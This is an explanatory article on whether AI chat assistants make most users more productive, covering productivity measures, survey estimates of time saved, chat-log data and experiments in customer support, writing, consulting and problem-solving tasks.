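# Do AI chat assistants make most users more productive? Use, time saved and measured output

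## What productivity means and how use of a chatbot could raise it

Chat assistants are general-purpose AI systems that people use by typing or speaking requests. Some, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are standalone programs, and others, such as Microsoft Copilot, are built into office software. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, office workers have used chat assistants to draft emails, summarise documents, write code and look things up. Economists have used surveys, experiments, payroll records and national accounts to study whether this makes most users more productive, and they have reached quite different answers.

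Much of the difference comes from measuring different things. Use, time saved, output, pay and national productivity can each change without the next one changing. A clerk can use an assistant every day without saving time, save an hour without producing more, or produce more for the same wage. National productivity can stay flat while thousands of clerks get faster, because they make up a small part of the workforce.

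### Output per hour

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital, so TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain.

Take an insurance office where ten clerks, each working eight hours, settle 400 claims a day. They settle five claims an hour. A rival office settles the same 400 claims with eight clerks and a software subscription, which makes 6.25 claims an hour, so its labour productivity is 25% higher. But suppose the subscription costs as much as two clerks. Both offices then spend the same to get the same result, and their TFP is equal. If another office with eight clerks and the same software settles 440 claims, its TFP is 10% higher, perhaps because it trains people better or because its manager knows which claims to leave to the software.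 The example adapts one about trench diggers and an excavator in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*

A chat assistant's licence usually costs little compared with a salary, so most of the studies measure labour productivity or part of it. Training staff and reorganising work cost more, and some economists argue that this spending holds measured productivity down at first and raises it later (the "productivity J-curve").

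Productivity depends as much on paid hours as on output. If an assistant saves a claims clerk an hour and she takes a longer lunch, her productivity stays the same, because her employer pays for the same hours and gets the same number of claims settled. If she uses the hour to settle five more claims, her productivity rises. It also rises if she settles the same number of claims and the office sends her home an hour early without pay for that hour.

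### From use to output

For an office or a whole economy, a rough formula connects use of the tool to output:

*gain in output per paid hour ≈ (share of workers who use it × share of their hours it saves × share of the saved time that becomes output) − share of all hours that others lose to checking and repairing the results*

This example uses invented round numbers. An office employs 100 people for 40 hours a week each, or 4,000 paid hours in total. Those who use a chat assistant spend five hours a week drafting, and the assistant cuts their drafting time by 40%.

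| Step | Hours gained per week | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting goes faster | 2 of 5 drafting hours, per user | 40% of drafting time |
| Drafting is only an eighth of a user's week | 2 of 40, per user | 5% of a user's hours |
| 40 of the 100 staff use the assistant | 80 of 4,000 | 2% of all hours |
| Half of the saved time becomes output | 40 of 4,000 | 1% |
| Colleagues spend 8 hours on checking and repair | 32 of 4,000 | 0.8% |

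The software's seller could truthfully advertise the 40% figure even though the office's accounts would show a gain of only 0.8%. The smaller gain is still worth having. US labour productivity has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a one-time gain of 0.8% equals between four and five months of ordinary growth.

The result depends heavily on how much of the saved time becomes output, which is the hardest of these quantities to observe. If the share is a tenth instead of a half, the office gains 0.2% and loses 0.2% to repairs, for no net gain. The share may well be low, at least for a while. Some employers do not know how much time AI saves their staff, or that their staff use it at all, and workers may respond by easing up, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). Alexander Bick, an economist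 at the bank, expects this to pass once firms notice and demand more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) compared the time that workers in South Korea said they saved with the extra output they reported, and found a correlation of 0.008, practically zero.

The formula also leaves out some things that would raise the total. It doesn't count improvements in quality, such as a better letter that took just as long to write. It excludes the gain when firms automate a task entirely and cut the jobs, which the St. Louis Fed points out cannot be measured by surveying workers. It also weights everyone's hours equally, which understates the gain if the heaviest users are also the best paid.

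*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applies the same arithmetic to real data. Researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations from autumn 2025 and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with Claude. The average task would have taken an estimated 1.4 hours alone, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. To estimate the effect on the US economy, the researchers weighted each task by its share of working time and wages, and counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. They estimated that US labour productivity growth would be 1.8% a year higher for ten years.

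This method rests on Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version in which the economy-wide gain depends on the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. This is why the 80% figure leads to a much smaller economy-wide gain. The Anthropic estimate also uses the most favourable value for every other quantity in the formula above: universal adoption within the decade, all saved time turned into output, and no time spent checking the work after the conversation ends.

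Anthropic (2026) then relaxed some of these assumptions, using conversations from November 2025, mostly with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on that kind of task lowered the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for the public chat service and 1.0 for the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The researchers also allowed for bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same hours in the classroom, and if planning cannot replace teaching, faster planning adds less to the whole job. Economists use an elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, where tasks depend on each other, the success-adjusted estimates fell further, to 0.8 and 0.6. At 1.5, where workers can shift towards whatever AI speeds up most, the estimate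 before adjusting for failures rose to between 2.2 and 2.6.

The starting figure of 1.8 depends heavily on which tasks are counted. In the larger 2026 sample, counting every task that appeared at least 15 times in a million conversations would have given roughly 5 points a year. Anthropic chose a stricter cut-off because it reproduced the earlier result. The sizes of the reductions are therefore more informative than the starting figure.

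Further gains are lost between the workplace and the national economy, at each level of what the economist Allas, in *AI and productivity*, calls a "ladder of leakage". A worker's saved hour turns into slack. A team keeps its old roles and routines, and the savings are too scattered to change its headcount. The firm leaves its budgets unchanged. Even a firm that does get more efficient wins customers slowly, because switching suppliers is inconvenient. And as some industries become more productive, spending and employment shift towards those that do not, an effect called Baumol's disease. Her remedy at every level is for somebody to move the time, money or people to a better use.

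### How researchers try to find out

Every claim that a tool saved time or raised output is a comparison with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so researchers estimate it in three main ways.

The cheapest way to measure a chatbot's effect on productivity is to ask people. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask American workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Generative AI is the survey term for AI that produces text, images or code on request. Surveys of this kind reach thousands of people in every sort of job, which no experiment does, and they are good at showing who uses the tools and how often. They are weaker at measuring time saved, because workers have to imagine how long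 the same work would have taken without AI. A further problem with managers' answers is that executives under constant pressure to show what they are doing with AI have an incentive to credit it with too much, as a Brookings review of labour-market research points out.

Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem, because people who take up a tool differ from those who do not (a selection effect). *Rural Sanitation in Indonesia*, a teaching case from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluations, illustrates this with an after-school tutoring programme. The pupils who sign up may be more motivated than the rest, or they may have poor grades, so a comparison could make the programme look better or worse than it is. Likewise, the first people in an office to try a chat assistant may be the quickest workers or those with more email than they can handle.

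Random assignment removes this difference. If a coin toss decides who gets a licence, the two groups are alike on average beforehand, including in ways researchers cannot measure, so a later gap between them is due to the licence or to chance. Some people who receive a licence never use it. Researchers usually count them anyway, comparing everyone who was offered a licence with everyone who was not, and call the result the intention-to-treat effect. This is the right figure for an employer deciding whether to buy licences, because the employer will pay for unused ones too.

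Researchers estimate the effect on people who take up the tool by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups. Suppose workers offered an assistant save one hour a week more on average than workers not offered one, and that 60% of the first group use an assistant, while 10% of the second find one themselves. The effect on those who use it because of the offer is 1 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1), or two hours a week. The one-hour and two-hour figures are both correct, but readers who confuse the two measures will think that studies disagree when they do not. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a trial in 66 firms, the 80% of workers who used the AI tool they received spent two hours less on email each week, but the average is smaller when it includes the 20% who did not use it.

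Experiments can mislead when people drop out or behave differently because they know they are being watched. Effects can also spill over from one group to the other, which matters more than usual with chat assistants. If a worker with a chatbot licence sends out sloppy AI-written drafts and a colleague in the comparison group has to fix them, the colleague looks slower and the tool looks better than it is. Trials also tend to be short and to take place in firms that were willing to try AI early, and Brookings cautions that results from early adopters may not carry over to other firms.

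When workers were not randomly assigned to use a tool, researchers often use difference-in-differences. They take the change in an outcome among adopters and subtract the change among non-adopters over the same period. If adopters' monthly earnings rise from 3,000 to 3,150 while non-adopters' rise from 2,800 to 2,900, the estimated gain is 150 − 100, or 50. The adopters' initial lead of 200 cancels out, so a fixed advantage in skill or pay does not bias the estimate. The method suits large sets of records covering years of real work, including effects on pay and employment that few experiments run long enough to detect. It assumes that, without the tool, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. J-PAL's *Test, learn, adapt* gives the example of a local economic shock that affects only one group, which would break this assumption. With chat assistants, the more likely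 problem is that ambitious workers adopt early and were already heading for raises. Checking whether the two groups' outcomes moved together before adoption helps, but it cannot prove that they would have continued to do so.

### What "most users" asks

Nearly all of these methods produce averages, and an average can be positive while the typical user gains very little. In the invented office above, 40 users save a total of 80 hours a week, an average of two hours each. If eight of them save eight hours each and the other 32 save half an hour each, the total is still 80 hours and the office's gain is still 0.8%, but the median user saves only 30 minutes. Real savings are uneven too. The St. Louis Fed reports that in the American survey, a third of daily users reported saving at least four hours a week, compared with about one in ten of those who used AI on only one day.

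The average gain may be enough for an employer, but finding out whether *most* users benefit requires knowing how gains vary from person to person. Randomised trials are of limited help because researchers see each worker either with the tool or without it, never both at once. They can therefore estimate the average gain, but not how many people gained. For example, they would find an average saving of two hours if everyone saved two hours, but also if half the users saved five hours and the other half lost one. Splitting the results by occupation, experience or frequency of use narrows the possibilities. Surveys can provide a figure for each person, but that figure is the person's own guess.

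## Surveys of American workers: who uses AI and how much time they say it saves

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) is the main running record of how much time Americans think AI saves them at work. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run it online every quarter with about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64, and have asked about generative AI since the summer of 2024. Respondents first read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples, and are then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *Mind the Gap*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2024, 33.3% of workers answered yes (FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). By May 2026 the figure was 45.2% (Nordqvist, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, 2026).

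Workers who used AI in the past week estimate how many extra hours they would have needed without it, choosing from brackets that range from less than one hour to more than four. Bick and colleagues count non-users as saving no time.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. The share of work hours saved rose from 1.4% in late 2024 to 1.6% in early 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

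### About two hours a week per user

The 2.2% is an average over all workers, including the majority who had not used AI that week. If users work roughly the same hours as other workers, dividing it by the 39.2% who had used AI gives a saving per user of 5.5% of working time (2.17 ÷ 39.2), or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) provides the weekly adoption rates needed to repeat this calculation for earlier quarters.

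| Survey date | Used generative AI for work last week | Share of all work hours saved | Implied saving per user, 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 26.3% | 1.4% | 2.1 hours |
| November 2025 | 35.2% | 2.0% | 2.3 hours |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% | 2.2% | 2.2 hours |

Time saved per user has hardly changed in eighteen months, even though the models improved a great deal. Nearly all the growth in total hours saved came from additional users. The survey may be missing some improvement, however. People who started using AI in 2026 probably have less use for it than those who started in 2024, which lowers the average. The survey also doesn't record the increase when a worker goes from saving five hours to saving ten, because both fall in its top bracket.

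The 6.3% of hours spent with AI comes to about 6.4 hours a week per user, much more than the time users say they save. If all the savings came from those hours, the same work would have taken about 8.6 hours without AI, a saving of roughly a quarter. That is far less than the 80% that Claude estimated for single tasks in Anthropic's study.

The answers may also be too high because the question can count work that people would not otherwise have done. Suppose an analyst uses a chatbot to make a slide deck she would otherwise have skipped. If making it by hand would have taken three hours, she could reasonably answer "three hours", even though her week got no shorter.

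The researchers got similar estimates when they repeated the survey. In January and February 2026, Bick, Blandin and Deming, with two German colleagues, used a different survey company to ask about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries the same questions. Among the American workers, 43% used generative AI for their job, and the reported time savings equaled 2.3% of all work hours. In the six European countries, an average of 32% used it, and the reported savings ranged from 1.0% to 1.8%.

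### The typical user and the heavy savers

The US Census Bureau asked a similar question in its March 2026 Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey and published the full range of answers, so we can see the typical user as well as the average. The bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that about 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Of those, 70% had used it in the past week, or 38.5% of all workers. That is very close to the RPS figure, even though the Census definition of AI is broader, including machine learning and voice recognition.

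| Time saved in the past week | Share of those who used AI that week | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the work take longer | 3% | 3% |
| None | 10% | 13% |
| Less than one hour | 25% | 38% |
| One to two hours | 31% | 69% |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 84% |
| More than four hours | 15% | 99% |

The median user falls about two-fifths of the way through the one-to-two-hour band, so the typical user probably saves a little under an hour and a half. The mean is higher, at about two hours, which is again close to the RPS. This estimate uses the midpoint of each band, but counts six hours for the top band and zero for users who lost time. On those assumptions, the 15% of users in the top band account for about 45% of all the hours saved.

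*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey, found that time savings were even more unevenly distributed. The researchers surveyed 38,375 adults between June and August 2026, of whom 20,275 had paid work. They counted workers as users only if they used AI for work at least once a month. By that standard, 55% of workers were not users, including 10% who had tried AI only once or twice. A third of workers (33%) used AI and said it saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of the hours saved. When the researchers valued each hour by household income, the top 10% of workers accounted for 68% of the total value.

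These numbers imply more total time saved than the RPS does. Lazer and colleagues found that half of all hours saved went to 8% of workers, each of whom must have reported at least eight hours. Averaged over the whole sample, that half is at least 0.64 hours per worker, so the total is at least 1.28 hours per worker, or about 3% of a 40-hour week.

The large savings reported in the Northeastern survey are also hard to reconcile with the Census results. In March, 15% of the workers who had used AI that week, or about 6% of all workers, said it saved them more than four hours. A few months later, 9% of the Northeastern sample said it saved them at least eight hours a week. Some of the difference could be real growth, since agents that carry out long tasks on their own spread during 2026. But eight hours is a full working day, and people who report saving that much may be giving a general impression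 more than an estimate.

The sample is another reason for caution. The Northeastern team recruited respondents through an online marketplace, with quotas for age, gender and race or ethnicity in each state, and then weighted the answers to match the US population. People opted in, so the researchers cannot calculate anyone's chance of being included (a non-probability sample). Weighting can correct for having too many graduates, but it does less to correct the results if graduates who fill in online surveys are keener on technology than other graduates.

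The RPS has the same weakness. Its respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people who answer surveys for a small payment. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) defend the survey by comparing its results with official statistics on matters for which they had not set quotas, such as earnings, job tenure and working from home, and they find close agreement. The RPS estimate of ChatGPT use also agrees with a survey that recruited people at random postal addresses and included people without internet access, but no such benchmark exists for hours saved.

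The Northeastern evidence is good support for the claim that a minority of workers account for most of the time saved, especially since the Census answers suggest the same, but the exact shares are less certain.

### Who saves the time

AI use and reported time savings vary more with education than with age or sex. In the Northeastern survey, 59% of workers with a graduate degree said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% of those whose education ended with high school. Most of that gap comes from the difference in how many use AI at all. In the graduate-degree group, 74% used it monthly, compared with 30% of the high-school group. Among users, about 80% of those with graduate degrees and 67% of those with only high school reported saving an hour or more. If high-school graduates used AI as widely as people with graduate degrees, and the same share of users saved an hour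 as now, 49% of them would save an hour, which would close three-quarters of the gap. This is a rough calculation, because workers who don't use AI may have jobs where it is little help, such as stacking shelves.

In information and technology, 74% of workers reported saving at least an hour, compared with 54% in banking and finance, 50% in professional services, 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality. Men were more likely than women to save an hour (38% against 27%), and workers aged 25 to 44 were more likely to do so than older or younger ones. The Census Bureau found that, among people who used AI at work, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the past week.

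But a worker's job only partly explains whether they use AI. The RPS researchers show respondents up to ten of the most important tasks in their occupation and ask which they do, and which they do with AI. Bick and colleagues call the pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task. People with nearly identical jobs therefore make different choices. Clerical workers use AI less than researchers' predictions of what it can do would suggest, perhaps because of data-privacy rules or weaker computer skills. Workers with a lot of autonomy tend to use it more than those predictions would suggest.

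About a third of the AI users in the Northeastern survey had received formal training from their employer, and 83% of them said they saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of the rest. Training probably doesn't explain the whole 16-point difference, because employers are more likely to pay for courses where AI already suits the work, and the survey cannot separate the two effects. *Mind the Gap*, by Bick and colleagues, also gives reason for doubt, since it found that training did not strongly predict AI use, though workers were much more likely to use AI if their firm encouraged it and supplied the tools.

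### Why adoption figures run from 18% to 78%

Three surveys from the last two months of 2025 found that 18% of American firms used AI, that 41% of workers did, and that 78% of the workforce was at a firm that did. Allen compares the surveys, and most of the difference between the figures comes from what each survey counts.

The 18%, 78% and 41% figures measure different things. The 18%, from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, is the share of firms that use AI, counting every firm equally. The 78%, from an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, weights firms by their number of employees, so it reflects the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI. The 41%, from the RPS, is the share of workers who use AI themselves. These shares can differ widely when a few large firms employ most workers. For example, if nine firms have ten employees each and don't use AI, and a tenth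 has 210 employees, half of whom use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 70% of people work at a firm that uses it, and 35% of workers use it themselves. In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees employ 56%.

The wording of the question made a large difference to the Census figure. Until November 2025 the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker whose office staff wrote their emails with ChatGPT could correctly answer no. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function. The share of firms saying yes rose from just under 10% in September to about 18% at the end of the year. Among manufacturers it rose by 159% between the old question and the new. European statistics suggest that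 even the new figure may be too low, because five times as many firms there use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Bick and colleagues argue that the new American question still misses some users.

The period matters just as much in surveys of workers. The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role, and in its 2026 results the share who count as users varies widely with the cut-off for frequency. The August figures come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, the May figures from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and the February figures from a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees.

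| Use of AI at work | February 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 50% | 52% | 53% |

Gallup recruits its survey panel by random sampling, so these figures are a useful check on the opt-in surveys. The Northeastern figure of 45% for monthly use fits well, falling between Gallup's 32% and 53%, and the Census answers imply that about 13% of workers used AI every day in March, the same as Gallup's February figure. Technology employees were the heaviest users in August, with 44% using AI daily, followed by employees in finance (29%) and professional services (24%). *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that a separate two-year study, in which Gallup took part, found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly, somewhat below Gallup's own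 figure for August.

The surveys also differ in scope. The RPS asks only about generative AI, while Gallup and the Census Bureau ask about AI in general. Many people do not notice AI inside other products, such as the summaries above Google's search results, so Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rate as a lower bound. Managers do not always know whether their staff use AI. About one firm in ten tells the Census Bureau that it does not know whether it uses AI, and some employees use chatbots without permission. Senior executives, however, may feel pressure to say that their firm is using AI. Allen thinks these gaps in knowledge and candour matter less than the difference between counting firms and counting people.

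Weekly use is the most informative of these measures for judging productivity. Someone who used a chatbot only twice last year would be counted in Gallup's 53% but cannot be saving an hour a week.

### How much chatbot use is for work

The number of people who use a chatbot is an even poorer guide to productivity at work, because most of their use is not for work. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Researchers at OpenAI and several universities used software to classify a sample of messages as work or non-work without reading them. The work share fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, as Gizmodo reported. The number of work messages still more than tripled over that year, but the number of other messages rose eightfold.

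In OpenAI's later data, the work share fell steadily from July 2024 through December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance kept to its past trend in the first quarter of 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives a higher work share for OpenAI's global data, 37.3%, but that still leaves most messages outside work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shows a similar pattern in four large developing countries, where personal use ranges from 55% of conversations in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil. Coursework makes up part of the rest, and work accounts for only 18.5% of conversations in India.

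The work share in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* can fall even if everyone is using ChatGPT for work more than before. The data, which run to September 2026, cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves, and leave out company subscriptions and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When an employer buys licences, its staff send their work messages from the new accounts, which lowers the work share on the old ones.

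Other products have quite different mixes of work and personal use. On Claude's public chat service, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, according to Anthropic (2026). Work made up the remaining 46% or so in both months. For the chat feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which employers buy for their staff, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) puts the work share at 82% to 89%.

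Help with a recipe or a tenancy dispute may be very valuable to the person who gets it, but it does not raise output per paid hour. Conversation logs also cannot show how many workers benefit, because they exclude people who do not use the product, and researchers usually have to use a classifier to infer the user's occupation from the text. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. The category can include both a lawyer editing a contract and a nurse editing a report.

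### Do most users save time, by their own account?

Most people who use AI in a given week say that it saves them time. In the Census survey, 86% of them reported some saving and 61% reported an hour or more. Among Northeastern's monthly users, 73% said they saved at least an hour a week. Of the 55% in the Census survey who had ever tried AI at work, three in ten had not used it in the past week, so only about 43% of the whole group reported saving an hour or more that week, and the median saving was less than an hour.

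On every measure, fewer than half of all workers report saving time with AI. The Census answers imply that about 24% of workers saved an hour or more in the survey week, and the Northeastern figure is 33%.

Gallup asks directly about productivity and gets equally favourable but vaguer answers. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency, including 17% who called it extremely positive. Only 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organisation works. Positive ratings were more common among people who used AI in more ways, rising from 45% of those with one or two uses to 90% of those with seven or more, but Kemp warns that people who find AI valuable are also more likely to look for new uses. In a later Gallup article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026)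 reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes.

These estimates depend on people judging their own speed, and software developers in one experiment misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower. If users overestimate by half, so that a reported hour and a half is really one hour, the typical weekly user still saves 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Extra corrections or a longer break could easily cancel a gain that small.

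## Customer support and writing: experiments that found large gains

Some early studies that measured workers' output, instead of relying on their own estimates, found gains several times larger than the 5.5% of working time that American users say they save. These gains were mostly on single tasks.

Customer support suits this kind of research because support centres already record how many problems each worker solves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) used the records of 5,172 human support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for an American business-software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025, but the AI tool it studied dates from 2020 and ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released two years before ChatGPT.

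The tool monitored each chat live and offered the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. Its makers had trained it further on past support chats, giving extra weight to chats by the best-performing agents. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two trainers ran these sessions. Managers also tended to send members of the same team to different sessions to keep enough people answering customers. Within a team, the average share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. This staggered rollout allowed a difference-in-differences comparison between agents who had just received the tool and agents still without it.

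The agents managers chose for the tool had resolved 2.0 issues an hour before getting it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The researchers estimated a gain of 23.9% when they adjusted only for month and location. When they compared each agent with their own earlier record and allowed for growing experience, the estimate fell to 15.2%, or 0.30 issues an hour on a starting average of 1.97. More than a third of the apparent gain therefore came from differences between the agents.

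Even 15.2% would be too high if managers had given the tool first to agents who were about to improve anyway. To check, the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date the tool first reached that agent's team, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results, although the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the treated agents with everyone else.

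The average chat had lasted 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter. Agents could also work on more chats at once, so they handled about 15% more per hour. The share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction barely changed, so on average the extra speed did not come from careless work.

New agents gained the most. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't, while agents who had been in the job for over a year resolved no more issues than before. The 2023 version of the paper reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novice and low-skilled agents, which is why the figures quoted elsewhere vary slightly.

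The tool sometimes broke down for a few minutes or hours while agents kept working. During these outages, agents who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. The improvement grew with time, and it appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them. This suggests that agents learned from the tool rather than only copying its suggestions. Outages were rare, however, and the estimates are imprecise. Chats were an estimated 15% to 25% shorter during outages, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working, and it is hard to believe that agents were really faster without it.

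### Writing and consulting tasks in 2023

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang tested ChatGPT in January and February 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They recruited 453 professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and paid each to write two short pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half were allowed to use ChatGPT for the second piece. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the pieces without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

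The control group took 27 minutes on average. Those offered ChatGPT took 11 minutes (40%) less, and their grades were 18% higher. These are intention-to-treat effects. About 80% of the people offered ChatGPT used it, and so did 10% to 20% of the control group. Dividing the 11 minutes by this difference in use gives a saving of roughly 16 to 18 minutes for people who used ChatGPT because of the offer.

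Most of that saving came from letting ChatGPT do the writing. A third of the treatment group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited it spent an average of 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and those who spent longer did not get better grades. The graders scored ChatGPT's unedited output as highly as the work of people who used it.

Two weeks later, 34% of the treatment group had used ChatGPT in their real job in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. But users rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of the non-users said it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

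*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), whose results were first released in September 2023, tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that graders scored their work about 40% higher on average.

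The researchers also deliberately chose one task that looked like ordinary consulting work but was beyond GPT-4's ability. According to the paper's abstract, consultants using the model were "19% less likely" to get it right. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the 19 refers to percentage points. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants answered correctly, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4. If those two groups were the same size, GPT-4 users were about 23% less likely to be right. They also finished sooner, and graders rated their recommendations higher, so measuring only speed and the graders' ratings would have suggested that AI improved their work on this task.

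Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what AI can do a "jagged technological frontier", because AI can do one task and fail at another that seems equally hard to a person. The consultants could not reliably tell which tasks AI could do, even in their own field.

### Later trials in China and Argentina

A randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested a tool much like the American one and found a far smaller effect. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, about half of them had an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models, which suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Access to it shortened chats by 1.1%, compared with 8.5% at the American company. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but just as many came back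 within three days with the same problem.

Part of the reason is that agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Using one in every chat would have shortened chats by an estimated 4.1%, still less than half the American figure. Differences in the work probably explain much of the rest. The American company's chats were long, and agents spent most of the time working out what was wrong. Alibaba's chats lasted under eight minutes, agents took only 36 seconds to identify the problem, and company rules limited the solutions they could offer. The effect was small even though every agent in the trial was fairly new, and new agents gained the most in the earlier study. The trial's results don't include issues resolved per hour, so they may miss gains from handling more chats at once.

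*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online trial of a newer model, GPT-4.1, in Argentina between September and November 2025. The 1,174 participants, aged 25 to 45, each received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria. They had to study a short report, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half could use the AI assistant. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or other post-school course with people who had less education.

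Scores are given in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores are spread. When scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average does better than about 84% of people. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. Offering AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 and the more educated group's by 0.834, which cut the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139. The less educated group scored higher with AI than the more educated group did without it.

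The time saving was small. The less educated group finished about one minute sooner and the more educated group a minute and a half sooner, on a task that took roughly ten and a half minutes without AI. Participants competed for gift cards awarded on the quality of their answers, so they had little reason to hurry. A survey that measured only hours saved would have missed most of the benefit.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without AI. Among the less educated participants, those who had been offered the assistant scored slightly higher than those who had not (by 0.171 standard deviations). The more educated participants showed no clear difference. Among people who had asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent little time on the task did as well on it as those who spent longer, but much worse on the follow-up questions. Participants chose how long to spend,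 so differences between the people may explain part of this gap. Still, the result resembles the evidence from outages, when only agents who had engaged with the suggestions kept their speed.

### Larger gains for novices

The weaker performers gained more in all four of the other studies too.

| Study | Measure | Change for weaker performers | Change for stronger performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Issues resolved per hour | +36% (lowest fifth) | No significant change (top fifth) |
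| Noy and Zhang | Grade out of 7 | +1 to 2 points | None |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | Quality of work on suitable tasks | +43% (below average) | +17% (above average) |
| Ni and colleagues | Customer rating out of 5 | +0.81 points (lowest fifth) | −0.28 points (top fifth) |

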